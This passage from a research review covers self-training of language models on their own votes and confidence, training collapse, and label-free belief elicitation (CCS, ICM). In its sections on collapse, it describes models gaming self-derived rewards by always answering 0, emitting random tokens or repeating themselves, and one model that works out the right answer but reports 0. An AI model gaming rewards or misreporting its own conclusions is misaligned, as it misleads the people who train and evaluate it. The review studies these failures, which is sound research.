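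Training with an external signal can also reduce detail. Li and colleagues trained the model with a scorer that had learned from claims checked against Wikipedia. On LongWiki, another set of long-answer questions, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Some self-derived signals preserve detail. Li and colleagues also trained a different model with Intuitor, which rewards confidence without splitting the text into claims. This raised precision on LongWiki from 0.532 to 0.580 and left recall almost unchanged.

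The paper's method adds a reward for covering a checklist of facts. The checklist for each prompt contains the Wikipedia-supported claims in eight answers sampled from the starting model. With this reward, LongFact recall rose from 0.614 to 0.776 and precision from 0.685 to 0.704. The method needs no lookups during training, and the paper describes the rewards as coming entirely from the model's internal knowledge, but the claims on the checklist were selected using Wikipedia.

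### Where the gains come from

Higher precision could come from leaving out doubtful claims, from stating known facts more often, or from getting new facts right.

There is good evidence that models learn to leave out doubtful claims. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the average Llama 1 biography lost 3.8 correct claims and 4.1 wrong ones. If the same number had been removed at random, about 5.3 would have been correct and 2.6 wrong. To test whether brevity alone would work, Chen and colleagues trained Phi-3 to prefer its shortest answers. Its biographies shrank to about 11 claims, but precision was still only 42.8%, so it matters which claims are left out.

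The gain also can't be explained only by the model picking its most likely words. Before fine-tuning, Phi-3 reached only 42.9% precision when it always chose the most probable token. Sampling many biographies and keeping the most consistent one raised this to 45.7%, still well below the fine-tuned model's 51.8%. The test biographies were about people outside the training set, so Phi-3 must have learned something more general, perhaps to avoid the kinds of detail it tends to make up.

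Where correct claims increased, as in the medical answers and Llama 3's longer texts, the most likely explanation is that the models got better at recalling facts they already knew. A single answer contains only part of what a model can recall. Li and colleagues' checklist supports this explanation, because every fact on it had already appeared in at least one of the model's own samples, and rewarding those facts improved recall on new prompts.

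None of these studies shows that training gave a model new correct beliefs. Counting claims isn't enough to show this, because the starting model might have given the same correct claims if asked. A researcher could check by turning each correct claim that appears only after training into a neutral question and putting it to the starting model many times. This would be easier with short questions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a suitable setup for studying factual recall, in which the model must answer single-step questions directly, without reasoning, and earns a reward for correct answers. Researchers could replace that reward with the model's own confidence, then compare its favoured answers before and after training to test directly whether it gained new correct beliefs.

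### A true belief and a misconception

Suppose a small model writes short biographies of Albert Einstein. When asked where he was born, it outputs the correct answer, Ulm, 70% of the time, and Munich, Berlin and Zurich 10% of the time each. When asked how he did in mathematics at school, it outputs the correct answer, "he excelled", only 20% of the time, and "he failed", a popular but false story, 80% of the time.

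Suppose a developer scores each claim by the share of the model's answers that agree with it. Of two drafts that differ only in the birthplace, the one with Ulm scores higher than the one with Munich, and the pair teaches the model to avoid a stray error. Of two drafts that differ only in the school story, the one in which he failed scores higher, and the pair teaches the misconception. If training multiplies the odds of the favoured claim by four in both cases, the results are:

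| Question | Favoured answer | Its share before | Its share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Ulm (right) | 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| School mathematics | Failed (wrong) | 80% | 94% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | | | 45% | 48% |

Average accuracy goes up, but the model now almost always repeats the misconception. In both cases, training makes the model's statements match its beliefs more closely.

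The actual methods would treat these drafts differently. Zhang and colleagues' version would prefer the claim to which the model assigns a higher probability of being true, which may not be the one it writes most often. Under Chen and colleagues' scoring, a claim with a 20% share would appear in about six of the 30 drafts, so the true and false stories would both count as consistent and neither would gain an advantage. This low threshold protects correct minority answers, but it also fails to penalize occasional errors that the model makes more than once.

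Tian and colleagues' method would also give the two stories about Einstein's schooling the same score, because it scores the question and ignores the claim. It would still spread the misconception, however. The question about mathematics scores 0.8 by maximum confidence and 0.68 by expected confidence, while the question about his birthplace scores 0.7 and 0.52. If two drafts were identical except that one mentioned his schooling and the other his birthplace, the one that mentioned his schooling would score higher. The model would learn to mention his schooling more often, and it would get the story wrong four times out of five.

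### Confident errors in the averages

None of these studies reports separate results for claims that the starting model was confidently wrong about. A gain in average accuracy could therefore hide damage like that in the Einstein example, especially if misconceptions make up only a small part of the test.

The choice of test topics adds to this concern. Tian and colleagues used well-known people and common medical conditions that have Wikipedia pages. Models were probably trained on many accurate texts about these topics, so their confident claims about them are more likely to be right than their confident claims about obscure or widely misunderstood subjects. TruthfulQA comes closest to a separate test of confident errors, and the self-derived signals made Llama 2 give more false answers on it. But the benchmark mixes misconceptions that the model holds firmly with others that it doesn't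 hold.

To separate them, a researcher could ask the starting model each test question 20 times and sort the questions by whether its most common answer is right and how often it gives that answer. Repeating this after training would show how many of the most common answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Tian and colleagues already had most of what this test requires, since they had resampled answers and a fact-checker for the same texts. Li and colleagues write that a reward based on what the starting model knows could reinforce its mistakes, which is partly why they trained their truthfulness scorer on Wikipedia.

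## Reinforcement learning on the model's own votes and certainty

In mathematics and science, a developer can hide the answer key during training, reward the model only for agreement or confidence, and then use the key to measure how accuracy changed. This tests self-training more cleanly than biographies do, because each problem has one answer that a program can check.

In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model with the majority-vote reward on problems without labels. The developer takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels change along with the model. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues developed much the same method at about the same time (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025).

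### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking each vote over 32 solutions. They used three sets of training problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past rounds of the AIME (a US school competition), and about 17,400 from the harder DAPO-17k. They tested the model on competition problems from outside these sets. With each set, its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. Training on MATH or AIME problems, voting matched reinforcement learning with the answer key. On DAPO-17k, voting reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved with the key.

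Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared voting with the answer key on more models. The last column below is the gain from voting as a share of the gain from the key:

| Model and task | Before training | Votes | Answer key | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% | 66% |
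| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 15.6% | 26.3% | 30.1% | 74% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 3.6% | 20.9% | 14% |

In the logic puzzles, the solver must work out which people in a group always lie and which always tell the truth. Qwen3-1.7B could solve almost none of them before training, so most of its votes were probably wrong, and training on those votes achieved little. Training on the answer key from the same starting point worked much better.

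The gains in mathematics look larger than they probably are. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, voting raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 from 31.2% to 76.2%. That starting score is below the 40.5% of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.2% for the same untrained Qwen3-4B on the same test. The gain is therefore either 45 points or five, depending on which starting score is used. The two starting scores most likely differ because of the prompt and the answer format. He and colleagues cite an explanation consistent with this, that early gains come from learning the correct output format. Some of the early improvement is therefore a model learning to present answers it could already work out.

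### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k twice, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from the answer key. Early in training, the model trained on votes did as well as the one trained on the key, or better, on three sets of competition problems. After that, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. Reward accuracy, which is how often the vote gives the same reward as the answer key would, also fell.

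To see whether poor settings were to blame, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the number of samples per problem. They did this for five self-derived rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training problems.

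That long run used one small model, but the pattern is common. On DAPO-17k, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked between 400 and 600 steps and then deteriorated, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving slowly. On MATH, where training on votes had matched training with the answer key, performance also collapsed when they trained for more than two passes through the data. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in Phi-4-mini and in all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested.

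The starting model has a large effect on how long the gains last. In He and colleagues' tests, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to nearly zero by step 200, but a Qwen model of the same size that had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer before collapsing too.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to science, with 1,024 training problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, kept its gains when trained on its own votes. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

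Training on its own votes improved Llama's accuracy once Rahman and colleagues had prepared the model. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full reasoning. But they kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so this preparation gave the model a good deal of outside information before the label-free stage began.

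### How each reward fails

He and colleagues compared the five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each one separately:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
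| Average log-probability | A high average over the tokens | Repetition |
| Token entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

The answers are short because the reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a fifty-token answer scores 0.08. The model can therefore raise its reward tenfold by leaving out its reasoning, even if its confidence in each token stays the same.

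Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but favors repetitive ones. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to about 0.06. He et al. suggest that a correction for length, such as taking the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias toward short answers. But average log-probability was one of the rewards they tested, and it led to repetition, so the correction seems to replace a bias toward short answers with one toward repetitive answers.

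Voting avoids both problems because it compares only the final answers. Self-certainty also declined slowly in this comparison, which covered one pass through the data, or about 250 steps. In Rahman and colleagues' longer runs, however, it ended in collapse for every model, including the mathematics specialist, which failed after about 200 steps.

### Training on one problem at a time

Average accuracy over thousands of problems can't show what happens to a particular wrong answer. He et al. therefore picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 rounds, with eight samples per round and average log-probability as the reward. They tracked each copy's greedy answer.

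In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its initial answer without changing whether that answer was right. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong. In the two runs that changed from wrong to right, the highest-reward sample was usually correct throughout training, even though the greedy answer began wrong. In the run that changed from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

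By the test proposed at the start, two corrections against one new error would be slight evidence that self-training can improve beliefs. But the numbers are far too small to show a net gain, and the two corrections may not be changes of belief. The greedy answer can differ from the model's most probable response. If the highest-reward samples were already correct, training probably made the greedy answer match a response the model already favoured.

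The result for the other 22 problems agrees with He and colleagues' convergence theorem for voting and with their single-problem voting runs, in which the leading answer never changed. It is the most direct evidence that these rewards make a model more confident in its existing errors. But the errors are in mathematics, and nobody has run the same experiment on popular misconceptions.

### Entrenchment and degeneration

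Two processes can make a model worse under these rewards. In entrenchment, a model that favours a wrong answer to a question becomes more certain of it. In degeneration, the model learns an output that earns the reward whatever the question. The two processes affect accuracy differently, though researchers often describe both as the model reinforcing its errors.

If entrenchment were the only process, accuracy would rise to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, and then level off. Right and wrong answers alike would become harder to change. Accuracy can fall below that level only if answers that began right become wrong. The theorem, which treats each question separately, does not predict that change.

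The reward accuracy measured by He and colleagues shows how far some models went beyond entrenchment. Suppose that five of eight samples answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and the right answer is 15. The vote rewards the five samples that answered 12 and not the two that answered 15, so it disagrees with the answer key on all seven. Both give the sample that answered 9 a reward of zero, so reward accuracy is 12.5% even though the vote is wrong. When the vote is right, reward accuracy is 100%. Reward accuracy can therefore fall close to zero over a whole set of problems only if the vote is wrong on almost all of them and few samples give a wrong answer other than the most common one. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B reached that point, so they must have lost nearly all the right majorities they began with.

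The outputs show the degeneration more plainly. After 846 steps of training on its own votes on science problems, Rahman and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 regardless of the problem. In one of the two responses they print, the model correctly calculates that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration. In the other, it correctly derives a formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It still gives 0 as the final answer to both. Every other sample also gave 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

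Shafayat and colleagues saw a more complete breakdown in their mathematics model. Its responses became essentially random strings of tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. They point out that this is an optimal solution to its training task, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. A model rewarded for confidence can similarly get a high reward by giving very short answers or repeating itself.

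Degeneration is a problem for the claim that self-derived signals can at least bring a model's answers into line with its beliefs. The model that worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0 was misreporting, and training on the vote had taught it to do so. If belief means the most common final answer, the model now "believes" 0, but this measure no longer tracks what the model can work out. A score of zero on such a problem overstates how much the model has lost, because its reasoning still contains the right answer, though this is much less clear for the model that wrote random tokens.

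The rise and fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show which process caused it. A slow decline could also come from an intermediate process, in which training strengthens a faulty method on some problems and the model starts using it on others that it used to solve correctly. He and colleagues also found the opposite effect, in which training on wrongly answered problems sometimes improved answers to other problems.

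### Removing the wrong votes

Wang and colleagues tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained models with majority votes as usual, but checked each vote against the answer key and gave a problem zero weight in the update if the vote was wrong.

They used GRPO, which sets the push on each sample by comparing its reward with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

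A positive value makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. For the eight samples in the earlier example, the values are:

| Final answer | Samples | Ordinary vote | Answer key | Vote with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

Training on the ordinary vote makes the right answer less likely and the popular wrong answer more likely. The mask prevents this, but doesn't teach the model the right answer.

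Performance stabilised with the mask in all three sizes of Qwen3, while ordinary voting led to the usual collapse. Wang and colleagues found the same trend in Phi-4-mini and on the logic puzzles. In a similar test, they shrank the updates from wrong votes almost to zero instead of removing them, and most models did about as well as with the full answer key. They also found that the share of correct pseudo-labels declined steadily before performance dropped sharply, which fits a feedback loop in which training on wrong votes makes the model worse, so it produces more of them.

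This is good evidence that the wrong votes cause the damage, since the other training settings were the same. It does not distinguish entrenchment from degeneration, because the mask blocks both. If a model starts to answer 0 to every question, nearly all its votes are wrong, so the mask removes them too. To separate the two, one could fix the mask in advance to cover only the problems that the starting model's majority vote got wrong. If training still collapsed, the cause would have to be votes that went wrong later.

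Training can also become unstable for reasons other than wrong votes. Wang and colleagues mention that Phi-4-mini tended to collapse under ordinary GRPO too when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On the logic puzzles, they needed that penalty to keep training stable.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels do less harm when they stay fixed. In a set of 2,048 problems, they replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer, found by drawing 96 samples before training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

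A likely reason for the difference is that fixed wrong labels vary from problem to problem, so the model can't match them all by always answering 0. Under voting, the labels change as soon as the model's answers do. But the comparison is imperfect, because even when 70% of the fixed labels were wrong, the other 30% supplied correct outside information that voting lacks. The runs with fixed labels also lasted only about 500 steps, and Qwen2.5-3B trained on votes showed no obvious problems for about that long before it collapsed.

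### The labels that remain

A developer who trains on votes still has to decide when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of labelled problems and keeping the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model. This works, but it makes the procedure depend on labels. Wang and colleagues likewise set out to maximise the performance of the best checkpoint in a run, but a good score for that checkpoint doesn't mean that the model was still good when training ended.

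Picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of outside information, far too little to teach a model the answers to thousands of problems. The early gains therefore come from the model's own signal. But the choice of checkpoint can determine whether the developer ends up with an improved model or a broken one.

Using the test problems to pick the best checkpoint can also exaggerate the gains. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about two percentage points, the highest score would be nearly four points too high on average. Picking the checkpoint with a separate set of labelled problems avoids this bias.

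Developers can spot some warning signs without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and in the model's distance from its starting point. A developer could watch for such a jump, or for the same final answer appearing on unrelated problems. These checks would catch sudden degeneration, though perhaps only after it had begun. They would be much less useful for detecting a gradual decline, in which the vote reward rises smoothly, as it does when training goes well.

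Labels can also enter before training, through the choice of problems. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each candidate problem and used the answer key to keep only the problems that the model got right between one and 15 times. This removed every problem that the model never solved, on which a vote would almost certainly be wrong, but their models still collapsed.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with an answer key. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on votes. Across seven models from three families, those that lasted longer under voting also tended to gain more from the key. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models reached this threshold after 14 to 195 steps. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared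 with 6.66 billion for training all seven on the answer key.

The method saves computation, but He and colleagues are wrong to claim that it needs no ground-truth labels. Training uses none, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the reward from the vote with the reward from the answer key, so nobody can tell when it has fallen below 1% without knowing some of the answers. At 32 problems per step, the model that lasted 195 steps saw about 6,200 problems, and a developer would need to label only a few hundred of them to notice that almost every vote was wrong. A warning sign that needs no labels might replace reward accuracy, but He and colleagues would have to show that it predicts the gains equally well.

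### Making collapse harder

The simplest precaution is to train on very few problems, which prevented collapse in He and colleagues' tests. For larger sets, Zhang and colleagues' Co-rewarding changes where the pseudo-labels come from. It has three versions:

- Co-rewarding-I adds a reworded copy of each problem. The majority answer to the copy becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the majority answer to the original becomes the pseudo-label for the copy.
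- Co-rewarding-II takes the votes from a second model, the teacher, whose weights slowly follow those of the model in training.
- Co-rewarding-III combines the two, so that the teacher's answers to one wording label the other.

If the two wordings produce different majority answers, Co-rewarding-I rewards samples on each wording for matching the other's majority. For example, if most samples give 12 for the original and 15 for the copy, training rewards 15 on the original and 12 on the copy, so neither answer can quickly become dominant. When both wordings produce the same majority, the method behaves much like ordinary voting.

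The teacher in Co-rewarding-II moves a little way toward the current model at each step:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha \cdot \text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{current model}$$

If α were fixed at 0.99, half of a lasting change in the current model's weights would reach the teacher after 69 steps. Zhang and colleagues instead change α during training, so that the teacher follows quickly at first and more slowly later. If the model finds a shortcut, such as always answering 0, the teacher still gives its older answers at first, so the shortcut initially gets no reward.

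Zhang and colleagues report stable training where the other self-derived rewards often collapsed, and an average improvement of 3.31 percentage points over those methods on mathematics. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and AMC and AIME 2024 are competitions:

| Training signal | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
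| None (starting model) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Co-rewarding-III | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

All three versions beat plain voting on the first three tests and came close to training with the answer key on two of them. On GSM8K, both they and plain voting beat training with the answer key, but the starting score of 28% on school word problems again suggests a problem with the answer format. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four tests, all three versions did slightly worse than plain voting. That test has only 30 problems, and the largest difference is worth less than one problem, so it may be noise.

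Co-rewarding makes the shortcuts harder to find but does not remove them. A model that answers 0 to both wordings of every problem would still earn the full reward under Co-rewarding-I. Under Co-rewarding-II, the teacher would eventually learn to answer 0 as well. Zhang and colleagues say in some places that their methods prevent collapse and in others that they make it more difficult. The weaker claim is better supported. The methods also offer little protection against entrenching an error that the model made before training began and repeats however the question is worded, because the answers to the reworded question and the teacher's answers will contain the same error.

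## Tests of methods that read out beliefs without labels

Training on votes or confidence rewards what a model writes, and a model can learn to write something unrelated to what it has worked out, as happened with the model that derived 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid this by looking for the model's own division of statements into true and false, which the developer then uses as the answer or as training labels. This is difficult because a model can divide statements in many ways besides true and false.

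### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known method of this kind is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It fits a probe to the model's activations using only the fact that a yes-or-no question cannot have both answers:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
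2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. This removes the effect of the words themselves, which would otherwise be the most obvious difference between the two groups.
4. Fit a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, choosing the weights that make a loss as small as possible.

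If *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one question is

$$L = \big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, because one of the two should be close to zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but the second term gives it a loss of 0.25.

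Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, covering tasks such as classifying film reviews and everyday reasoning. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than made it misreport beliefs that CCS then recovered.

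Unlike a probe fitted with labels, CCS does not assume that the model agrees with the people who wrote the labels, an advantage that *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out. If the model represents a claim as true but the labellers think it is false, a labelled probe learns the labellers' view.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

The CCS loss doesn't refer to truth and requires only a feature that flips between the two texts of a pair. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h* answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to every other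 question. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero.

The theorem shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that anyone would find it in a real model. A language model has little reason to represent whether the number of letters is even, so a simple probe on its activations probably could not detect this. The feature CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by making other features stand out.

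The first test added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On the original prompts, unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. With the random words added, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead separated Banana from Shed perfectly. So did two simpler methods, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so the word alone cannot tell them apart. The probes must have used a combination of the word and the answer, such as "positive" after Banana and "negative" after Shed.

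In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their output mostly did not depend on the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one in Alice's opinion.

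Another experiment rules out that explanation, though its results are weaker. The task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the test texts, but almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answers she would have given for companies, while classifying other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic.

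Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to run into the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. Burns had argued in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so a developer could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Nobody has counted such features in a large model, so the disagreement remains open.

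### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to get around the weakness of CCS by requiring labels to fit together across many statements. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), does not use activations. It looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled statements}) \;-\; I$$

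Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a statement and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label. The sum measures mutual predictability. Each term is computed from the probability the model gives *y<sub>i</sub>* when the prompt contains all the other statements and their labels. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between mutual predictability and *I*. In the coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues, each label depends only on the earlier ones instead of on all the others.

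Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Four sets of labels avoid contradiction. Two of these follow a single pattern, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The model assigns a higher probability to the first because it has learned what "harmless" means. This gives ICM an advantage over CCS, which cannot tell a set of labels from its exact opposite.

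Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and with the number of steps so far.

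Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape from a poor start. At the first step, the published settings give a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. By the thousandth step, that chance falls to about 2%.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter version for school mathematics and the 70-billion one for the other tasks. These are the accuracies on test examples:

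| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Picking the blog post by a man | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where one human annotator labelled each example. The Alpaca test counts the majority view of four annotators as correct, so ICM did better than single annotators at predicting a group's majority view. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so that test is the clearest case of a label-free method eliciting something that human labellers could not have supplied.

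A faster variant of ICM also labelled 5,000 pairs of responses to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model was trained on those labels, and the assistant was trained on the reward model's scores. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. But these evaluation scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's standards for a good response and provide little evidence about factual accuracy.

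ICM cannot find a concept that the model does not already associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not connect good poetry with the sun. Wen and colleagues also expect the model's existing abilities to limit ICM. On two hard parts of a test for reward models, most of the reward models they trained scored close to chance, but one trained from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

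### How much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which parts of ICM made it work. Their main alternative was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some statements, sees those labels as examples in its prompt while labeling new statements, and repeats the process. After each round, they removed contradictions by keeping the label the model was most confident in. Using the final labels as examples in prompts recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and one given correct examples. With fine-tuning, the labels recovered 91% to 99%. They did not compute mutual predictability directly, though bootstrapping probably increases it as a side effect.

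Even example prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about which statements are true, so they can only have shown the model what kind of task it was doing. The starting scores were also too low because Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a space. Llama normally treats a space as part of the next word, so when a prompt ends in one, it predicts a number instead of "True" or "False".

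In Wen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged GSM8K solutions correctly 48% of the time when asked directly, and 77% of the time after training on ICM labels. If a model's beliefs are whatever it answers when asked directly, training made them much more accurate without outside labels. But if random examples can produce much of the same improvement, the direct answers were a poor measure of what the model believed, and training mostly brought its answers into line with beliefs it already had.

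Results with larger training sets support this reading. With about 2,000 examples, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on self-made labels worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points. Self-made labels mostly brought no further gain, and in some runs accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger runs on correct labels taught the models something new instead of only bringing out what they could already do. They did not test ICM at this size.

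They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The rule for removing contradictions on that benchmark used the correct labels, requiring two answers to a question to share a label if the benchmark marked both as true or both as false. For example, one question asks for Europe's largest city that is not a seat of national government, and the benchmark has four false answers to it: London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the rule, these are either all true or all false, so a model that can confidently label one of them, or recognize that they cannot all be true, can label all four. Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so this leak probably doesn't explain most of the gain, but the 90.9% result still relied partly on the correct labels.

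Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and a developer without ground-truth labels could not have known to stop at 75%.

### Coherent answers for any group

The coherence of labels affects what a model learns from them, even when their accuracy is the same. Wen and colleagues randomly altered labels until they were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, and models given the altered labels did worse than models given ICM's. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same effect for opinions, with a difference of about eight percentage points on two sets of survey questions.

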